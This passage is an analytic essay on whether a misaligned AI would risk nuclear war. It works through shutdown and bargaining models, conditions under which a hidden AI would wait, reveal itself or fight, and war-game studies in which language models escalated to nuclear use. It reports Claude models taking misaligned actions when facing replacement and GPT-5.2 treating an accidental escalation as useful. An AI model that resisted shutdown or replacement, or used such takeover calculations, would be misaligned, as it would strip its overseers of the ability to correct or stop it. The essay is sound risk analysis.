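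This comparison assumes that the AI plans carefully and has a fixed goal, but a weaker system may not. It might overrate its chances and act when it should have waited. If its goals were vague or changeable, it might not mind retraining. An AI with a real chance of taking over would presumably reason well about the world, but it might still reason badly about its own future versions, because little in its training would have taught it to think about them. An AI could also say openly what it wants instead of waiting in secret or attempting a takeover. That might be the better choice if it were much weaker than everyone else combined, which is the reason few people with ambitious goals consider conquering the world.

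### How long models last now

Developers are replacing their models quickly in 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a post on a technical blog, lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced models only about ten weeks old. Developers keep older models on sale for longer. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI says it retires models that are "two generations back" and plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026.

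The table shows how long some models stayed available to programmers. The Claude 3 dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page. The OpenAI dates come from TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), and the tentative date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Months available |
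|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (tentative) | 14 |

None of these models lasted even half of the five years in the example. Retirement does not delete a model, but if it ended an AI's prospects, a five-year plan would be worthless to it and almost any gamble would look better. Developers usually announce retirements in advance. OpenAI said in June that it would retire GPT-5 in December, and Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. An AI that knew its retirement date could wait safely until shortly before it, so its temptation to act would come in the last few months instead of evenly over the years.

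Developers may also keep the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). Anthropic also interviews models about their retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that the pledge to keep weights went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, so an AI elsewhere could not count on the same treatment.

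Safety was one of Anthropic's reasons for pledging to preserve model weights. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in tests the prospect of replacement by a newer version, with no other recourse, led some Claude models to take misaligned actions. The tests were staged and did not involve war, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI would accept replacement calmly. Stored weights give an AI something to lose in a nuclear war, which might destroy every copy. They matter less to an AI with goals in the world, because a stored model can do nothing until someone runs it again, and people are unlikely to run a model whose goal they know is misaligned. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* supports the pledge as a precedent but doubts that keeping the weights benefits the models as much as it first seems to.

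An AI that cares about its goal and not about itself would object to being replaced mainly if its successor might have a different goal. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance each year that its developers will replace it, and a separate 4 per cent chance that someone will discover what it is doing. If each successor has a 90 per cent chance of sharing its goal, the yearly risk of waiting is about 10 per cent. If each successor has a 70 per cent chance, the yearly risk is about 21 per cent, which is high enough to make the illustrative war better for the AI than the five-year wait. A company that trains each model in much the same way might keep producing similar goals. If it changed its methods because it had noticed a problem, the old goal would probably disappear.

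The pace of releases in 2026 is not enough to estimate the yearly risk, because nobody knows how often successors would share a misaligned goal. But it does show that the risk could be very high for an AI that cared about its own survival, or whose goal was a one-off accident of training.

### A formal model of shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI facing shutdown would rather fight. In each period the AI earns a reward r for carrying on with its task, and people shut it down for good with probability p. It values each period's reward at a fraction γ of the reward one period sooner, so an AI with γ close to 1 is patient. If it never resists, its expected reward is:

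r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it seizes control at once, it pays a one-off cost C and then carries on without any risk of shutdown, which gives:

γr / (1 − γ) − C

An AI with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period would value cooperation at about 50 periods of reward and control at 99, so it would fight if it expected to lose less than about 49 periods of reward in the war. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it would fight only if it expected to lose less than about 3.7 periods. An AI with γ at 0.5 would not fight even if war lost it nothing and the risk of shutdown were 50 per cent. Patience makes this AI more dangerous because it gives more weight to the future rewards that a shutdown would take away.

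Saklakov assumes that the AI always wins if it fights, which is far from true of a nuclear war. If control has an average value of 0.20, as in the illustrative war, fighting is worth about 20 periods of reward to the patient AI instead of 99. It would cooperate at a 1 per cent risk of shutdown and start the war only if the risk rose above about 4 per cent. That threshold is much lower than the 19.7 per cent in the five-year example because this AI expects to face the risk for ever, while the waiting AI expects the risk to end after five years.

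In the model, the AI also acts either immediately or never, but Saklakov notes that this would change if waiting improved its odds or lowered its costs. That exception is probably more realistic, since a peaceful route gets easier as an AI becomes more capable. The model also assumes that control brings safety from shutdown but no extra resources, so it understates what an AI with very large ambitions would gain by fighting.

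Saklakov then adds the possibility that people act first. If both sides know the AI would lose nothing by fighting, people do best to shut it down before it tries, and the AI should expect them to. Peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting. But people do not know what an AI would gain from a fight, and Saklakov argues that computing this could be impossibly hard for a complex system. Even so, suspicion alone might make peace unstable, since every sign that people are about to act raises the AI's risk of being shut down. The obvious remedy is to make cooperation worth more to the AI, which requires a deal.

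### Why a deal should be possible

War is wasteful, as Gartzke assumed, and in 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies his answer to AI. Suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, and the winner would take what was left. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. Those two values add up to 1 − d, so both sides can do better by sharing what the war would have destroyed. They both prefer peace if the AI's share is between:

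p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The most people would give the AI to avoid war is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the share of resources war would destroy. Goldstein's paper prints this upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what war is worth to people. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources, war is worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to people. Both sides would then do better than war under any deal that gives the AI between 24 and 44 per cent of the resources.

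A more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If a war would destroy 90 per cent of the resources and the AI's chance of winning were still 30 per cent, both sides would prefer any deal that gave the AI between 3 and 93 per cent of them to fighting. On this model, people and an AI have the strongest reason to bargain when the alternative is nuclear war.

But both sides need a deal to compare war with, and at present there is none, so a misaligned AI still has little to lose by fighting. The model also applies only to AIs of roughly human power. Goldstein compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who loses too little to have a reason to bargain. An AI that strong would probably have little use for a nuclear war.

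### Why a deal might fail

Fearon argues that wars happen because the two sides sometimes disagree about who would win, or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between people and AIs.

First, the two sides may disagree about the AI's chance of winning. Suppose again that war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. If the AI thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it will want at least 48 per cent of the resources. If people think its chance is 30 per cent, they will offer at most 44 per cent, and no deal is possible. In general, bargaining fails when the AI's estimate exceeds people's by more than d / (1 − d), where d is the share of resources that war would destroy. Here, that is 25 percentage points.

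Goldstein expects people and AIs to differ widely in their estimates of who would win. Test scores do not translate into a chance of winning a war, and there have been no wars between people and AIs to learn from. AIs might fight mainly over computers and information, at speeds people cannot follow, and nobody can read an AI's plans from its internal workings. The two sides may also reason differently from the same evidence. Many people think AIs will never be more than obedient tools, so they may not see anything to bargain about. This uncertainty would also make bluffing work better than usual.

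These problems are real, but they matter less for a nuclear war. If a war would destroy more than half of the resources, an even split would leave each side better off than fighting, even if both were certain of winning. Disagreement about the winner could then never rule out a deal. The two sides could still disagree about how much a war would destroy, and an AI might refuse every offer if it expected the factories it needed to survive the war.

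Broken promises are a greater obstacle. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 30 per cent now but will be 90 per cent in a few years, and that a war would still destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake. If people fight now, they can expect 0.56 in this period and, because the winner keeps its gains, 0.56 in the next, or 1.12 in total. If they make peace, the AI can offer them at most everything in this period, which is worth 1. Once it is stronger, it can cut their share to 0.08 in the next period, leaving them with 1.08 in total. They would therefore fight even if the AI offered them everything today.

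Both sides would prefer a fair and permanent division, but a growing AI has no way to bind its future self to one. Goldstein expects AI to become steadily more powerful as developers use more data and computing, with occasional sudden jumps. Some of the most important compromises would also shift the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little more dangerous. If the AI accepts an off switch, it gives up most of its power to enforce the rest of the deal.

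People in this position would shut the AI down while it was weak rather than start a nuclear war to stop it, and they would lose far less than 20 per cent of the world's resources by doing so. Lack of trust can therefore explain why people might refuse to deal with an AI. Their refusal raises the risk it runs in each year it waits, so war looks better to the AI by comparison, although its prospects in a war are no better than before.

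Trust might still grow in small steps. Shulman told Patel that people would find it hard to check an AI's promise to treat them well later, but could immediately verify the benefits of some things an AI could offer. Goldstein suggests giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, because trade gives both sides more to lose from a war. He also suggests limiting how fast AI improves and measuring its abilities better, which would make promises easier to believe and disagreements smaller.

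Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AIs could be hard to limit. Like Kahn, he thinks wars can stop at thresholds that both sides recognise, and he adds that each side holds back partly because the other could answer in kind. People and AIs may not share such thresholds, because AIs may have no cities or civilians to protect and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In his example both sides prefer restraint, but each will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If an AI instead brought about a war between states, the states would still share those thresholds, though they might not keep to them.

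Goldstein's AIs are already known opponents, whereas a misaligned AI that is hiding would have to reveal itself before it could bargain. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, waiting five years gives the square-root AI an expected utility of 0.35, compared with 0.32 for a guaranteed tenth of the world's resources, so even this cautious AI would rather stay hidden. At 20 per cent, waiting gives only 0.20, so the AI would do better to accept the tenth if it believes the promise. If it doesn't, its best option is war, at 0.26. Closer supervision without a credible offer could therefore make an AI more willing to risk a war, unless it also lowered the AI's chance of starting one.

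## Checking for AIs to which the argument does not apply

Every comparison of war with waiting has assumed an AI that needs working industry afterwards, has no serious rivals and acts sensibly on its estimate of the odds. Many possible AIs would lack one of these traits. One of the four premises fails for them, and the unpredictability of a nuclear war might do little to deter them.

### An AI that could rebuild

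The second premise, that a misaligned AI needs a workable outcome, rests mainly on AIs' dependence on people. AI Impacts makes this point in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It argues that an AI can defeat people and still gain nothing, because it would also lose the people who keep it running. The chips in data centres last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can do each step, and much of what they know is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

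If chips failed at a steady rate with an average life of six years, and nobody replaced them, 43 per cent would still work after five years and 19 per cent after ten. So an AI that lost its suppliers would have perhaps a decade to learn to make chips.

A capable AI might learn to do all of this itself, but AI Impacts thinks it would have to practise first, or its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Robots as dexterous as human hands would help, but most people have such hands and still need years to learn a trade. People would also probably notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own power grid, even if they did not notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade engineers to work for it until it had learned, but it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people in many countries, which is harder than winning over a few people of its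 choice.

One reader fairly objected that the essay never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks partial solutions. An AI could at least stretch its supply by running fewer chips. The essay is also about killing everyone, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive, and some of them could repair power lines. But they would find it much harder to restart the chip industry, because its factories are in a handful of countries that might be at war or starving, so the dependence argument is strong for the AIs of 2026.

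Carl Shulman gave Patel a reason to think it will weaken. Governments fear mutual destruction because they and their people would die in it. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so the goals it ends up with probably don't include keeping any particular copy alive. Such an AI would need only some copies to survive, along with enough equipment to rebuild. A small industrial base that made more parts than it lost to wear would grow, and could eventually replace everything a war had destroyed. Shulman thinks nothing would stop AIs with such a base from using weapons of mass destruction against everything outside it.

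The AI would also have to be patient. Suppose the base starts at a thousandth of the size of pre-war industry and its equipment wears out at about 17 per cent a year, the rate for chips that last six years. If each year it built new equipment equal to 30 per cent of its capacity, it would take about 55 years to reach the pre-war level. If it built 100 per cent, it would take about 11 years. An AI that valued each year at 99 per cent of the one before would lose about 10 per cent of its goal's value in an 11-year delay and 42 per cent in a 55-year one. If it valued each year at 90 per cent of the one before, it would lose more than two-thirds in 11 years and nearly everything in 55.

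Patience matters a great deal in the illustrative war, which gave the AI a 60 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. If, in half of those cases, a self-sufficient base left the AI with a crippled position instead, and the AI valued crippled positions at 0.2, the war's score would rise only from 0.20 to 0.26. If the AI valued them at 0.9 because it was content to rebuild slowly, the score would be 0.645, well above the 0.354 it could expect from waiting five years at a 10 per cent yearly risk.

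Shulman calls such a base "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology it would have to be very large, because chip factories alone depend on huge supply chains. A compact version would need something like a far more advanced 3D printer, which AIs would have to invent first. The printer might be worse than today's specialised factories, but it could make the parts for its own replacement. An AI able to invent one would probably also have excellent peaceful options, so it might never need a war unless people were about to stop it.

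The clearest sign of this exception would be factories, including chip factories, that ran for years without staff or outside supplies. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI learning to run factories this way. But companies have commercial reasons to automate factories, so people could mistake this sign for ordinary progress.

### Goals that a ruined world would satisfy

An AI might also not care that it was dooming itself. AI Impacts accepts that its argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals. Such an AI would have little reason to start a war, but nothing would deter it from one either. If an action helped with today's task but made a war more likely next month, the AI would ignore that risk.

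A purely destructive goal is more obviously dangerous. AI Impacts points out that some people kill others and then themselves, and thinks the AI equivalent deserves attention, though less than AIs that kill to gain power. An AI that wanted to end industrial society would count nearly every outcome of a large nuclear war as a success, so it would care little which one occurred. A war would probably fall short for an AI that wanted everyone dead, since the RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive. Developers have no reason to train either goal on purpose. The most likely source is a person who wants the destruction and alters a model to want it too.

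Some innocent-looking goals have the same flaw. For example, an AI might have the goal of keeping the number of data leaks from a company at zero. A nuclear war that destroyed the company would achieve this. Nobody who thought it through would choose this goal, but training could produce it, because a leak counter reads zero whether the company is well protected or no longer exists. The AI would need no chips or power after the war, as long as it was confident that the company would be gone. Goals of making or discovering things do not have this flaw, because a dead world would produce no new paper clips or proofs.

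Developers could look for such goals by putting an AI in simulated environments where it could either do its job or wreck the environment. If the AI was indifferent between the two, they would have found a serious problem. They would learn less from an AI that always did the job, because a capable AI might have recognised the test.

### An AI with rivals

The third premise is that the AI has less risky routes to power, but a rival AI could get there first. In the earlier example, waiting five years at a 10 per cent yearly risk was worth 0.354. If there were also a separate 15 per cent chance each year that a rival would take over, waiting would be worth:

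0.60 × (0.90 × 0.85)⁵ = 0.157

A risk-neutral AI would then prefer the illustrative war, at 0.20.

But the rival might also survive the war. Shulman told Patel that AIs that do not work together could be like lions with neighbouring territories. A lion that attacks a neighbour may die, and even if it wins it has removed only one of many competitors, so the lions that stay out of the fight do best. If there were an even chance that an undamaged rival would take whatever the AI gained from the war, the war would be worth 0.10, and waiting would again be the better choice. Fear of a rival is therefore a reason to start a war only if the war would hurt the rival more than the AI that started it. An AI that could not predict which data centres would survive would struggle to be sure of that, so unpredictability still deters it.

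Unpredictability deters an AI much less if the AI thinks a rival's victory would be worse than the ruin of both. Suppose that waiting gives an AI a 30 per cent chance of winning and its rival a 70 per cent chance, and that the AI considers the rival's victory as bad as its own would be good. If its own victory scores 1 and the ruin of both scores 0, waiting scores 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40. The AI would then have a reason to start a war even if it were certain that the war would ruin both.

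Such direct opposition is probably rare among AIs whose goals arose by accident in training. An AI that wants to prove theorems would get no theorems if an AI that wants to make paper clips took over, but that would be no worse for it than being switched off. Opposition is more likely between AIs trained by rival governments to defeat each other. If several AIs of similar power had conflicting goals and no way to make binding promises to one another, that would be a sign that this exception had become relevant.

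### An AI that judges badly

The fourth premise, that the AI chooses by weighing its options, is the easiest to test on existing systems. Researchers have done so mainly by asking language models to play national leaders in a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations, using models that are now very old. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern, and some got into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

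In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the early Cold War. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a much larger army, 347 warheads and a leader who liked taking risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum. In the other twelve, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win.

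In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they had started. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional, and ten were nuclear, from hinting at nuclear weapons to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers that Payne used to rank them.

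Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, the simulation had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, of replacing that choice with an option one to three steps higher. The simulation told the model that this had been an accident, but showed its opponent only the harsher action.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side did more than hint at nuclear use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes models threatening nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, but the paper reports actual use at that rate. The wins in the table exclude games in which a model played itself.

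| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | None |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |

In the whole tournament, no model chose any of the eight concessions, even a symbolic one, and models returned their forces to the starting line in only about 7 per cent of their choices. Losing models sometimes reduced the violence. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of actual nuclear use.

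A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. It used a nuclear weapon in one of its six games without a deadline, and lost to every other model it faced. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games and won six. Payne suspects its training rewarded it for avoiding harmful answers, and that this made it less willing to escalate but didn't rule escalation out. He admits nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

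The models' reasoning shows that they often spotted a danger and then disregarded it, which is more revealing than the 95 per cent. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalating, and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in the same turn. Gemini noticed that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats could be hiding a real attack, but it still forecast something milder, and GPT-5.2 destroyed it that turn. The argument from unpredictability needs an AI that recognises uncertainty and then acts on it, and these models were much better at recognising uncertainty than at acting on it.

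### How much role-play reveals

Payne's design probably made nuclear use look more attractive than it would be in reality. In the briefing for one deadline scenario, the models read that success required decisive nuclear action before the enemy struck. In another, they read that their nation faced annihilation and they had to consider every option. All three instances of all-out war came from these two scenarios. The rules also gave territory, the only thing that counted towards winning, to whichever side acted more forcefully. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a player that conceded lost territory. A model that treated this as a game and played to win was not necessarily showing poor judgment.

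Payne answers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models by pointing out that each model played both sides and that their styles differed sharply in the same setting. This is good evidence that the setting did not dictate the results, but it does not show that any model treated the stakes as real. Payne also thinks the models may lack the fear that restrains human leaders. People can find even a simulated nuclear war disturbing. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the last message in the Proud Prophet game was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here."

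Other critics doubt that the study reveals much about wars that people would fight. According to War on the Rocks, it is more useful to the companies that train the models. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay writes that the King's results offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave language models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games, then ran hundreds of simulations of possible American wars with China and Russia. The models usually used nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional conventional war, rather than when their state was about to collapse. The strikes were mostly limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. But the material Keay supplied may have steered the models towards these results.

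A simpler experiment shows that a model's response can depend on whether it thinks it is playing a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country called Alpha in the last round of a ten-round contest for a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not, so a launch meant certain victory and no retaliation. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

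In one version Alpha was already winning by 55 per cent to 10 and had no need to launch. GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet never launched when Touchent wrote the prompt in Japanese. In a separate test, he told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent did not mention civilians or ethics, but Sonnet sometimes did. In the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 where it mentioned them and 11 of the 17 where it did not.

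Touchent removed every uncertainty that might deter a real AI, so his experiment cannot show whether uncertainty deters AIs. But it suggests that little else restrains some models once they think a war is a game. The refusals are not very reassuring either, because a model could mistake a real situation for a game.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint when they asked for one decision at a time. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, had them advise each of the nine nuclear states in turn, and asked every question five times. The models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 per cent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, but fewer than 2 per cent recommended using them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using them.

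Payne's 95 per cent is higher partly because it is a share of games, while the benchmark's figure is a share of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice independently carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include it. With a 2 per cent chance, nearly half would. So Payne's models were more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. An AI that faced many crises would likewise need a very low rate of rash choices in each one to avoid nuclear use.

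In the benchmark, models also often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because states have different doctrines. Jensen's team also used a setting that deliberately varies a model's answers, and had no human answers to compare them with. Even so, a model that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and diplomacy in another, given the same facts, is not weighing the options as steadily as the fourth premise assumes.

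Newer models have already replaced the three models Payne tested, as he expected. Better judgement in new models would be encouraging, but tests would still need to show that a model's choices followed from its own estimates of the risk and stayed the same when researchers changed the language, the deadline or the story.

### Caution learned from small gambles

In experiments cited by Forethought, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles worth up to $100, then offered it choices with astronomically large prizes. The safe option, "Cooperate", gave a good chance of a modest amount, and the risky one, "Rebel", gave a smaller chance of an enormous amount.

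Before training, the model cooperated in about 2 per cent of these choices, so it was almost indifferent to risk. The two best training methods raised that to about 70 per cent. A method that rewarded the model for preferring one answer to another reached 52 per cent, and one that directly adjusted its internal activity reached 39 per cent. Larger and smaller models gave similar results, as did models from other companies. The caution partly carried over to gambles with computing time, human lives and a user's money.

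That effect is real but too inconsistent to be a safeguard. An AI that cooperated 70 per cent of the time, independently at each opportunity to rebel, would have only a 17 per cent chance of cooperating at all of the first five. Over 1,000 opportunities, even an AI that cooperated 99.9 per cent of the time would have a 63 per cent chance of rebelling at least once. Real choices would not be independent, but a useful safeguard would still need to be far more consistent than this.

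The models also tended to point out that the largest prizes exceeded the world economy, so the researchers told them to treat the figures as equally vast amounts of real resources. A model may answer such puzzles with arithmetic it would never use to decide what to do itself, and nobody knows whether its answers overstate or understate the risks it would take. In 2026 AI agents also took conspicuous risks on real computer systems to achieve narrow test goals, so recklessness is not limited to puzzles and war games.

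### A war nobody chose

A war could also start by accident or because people decided to fight. The argument covers neither case, even if all four premises are true, because it is about what an AI would choose.

In Payne's games, an accident could turn a model's choice into a more severe action. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, about what his rules would produce, since 20 nuclear moves with a 10 per cent chance of an accident each would include at least one accident 88 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but the simulation twice raised its choice to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. In one game the model had issued a final nuclear warning, and in the other it had ordered several strikes that it called "strictly limited" to military targets. Payne set the accident rate himself, so his games cannot show how common accidents would be in a real crisis.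 But an AI that chooses to stop just short of catastrophe could still cause one by accident.

The models did not always treat accidents as something to correct. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent, which had no way to know the move was accidental, might now think GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably, and that this could be useful.

A misaligned AI that planned to wait would have a reason to prevent unplanned nuclear wars. If the chance of such a war were 1 per cent a year, an AI that waited ten years would face a chance of about 10 per cent that one would wreck the industry it was counting on. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 1 per cent. So the AI might want calm relations between governments. But it could not openly explain why, and it might misjudge how governments would respond to its other activities. Geist and Lohn warn that states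 may act rashly if they merely believe an enemy can find their weapons, and this applies whatever the AI intends.

Human leaders can also start a war with an AI's honest help. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but language models may still shape the analysis and options that leaders see. In their benchmark, the models recommended nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and the researchers worry that software that routinely recommends such threats could make them seem normal. A leader who followed that advice would still be the one making the decision, and the AI that gave it could have no hidden goals.
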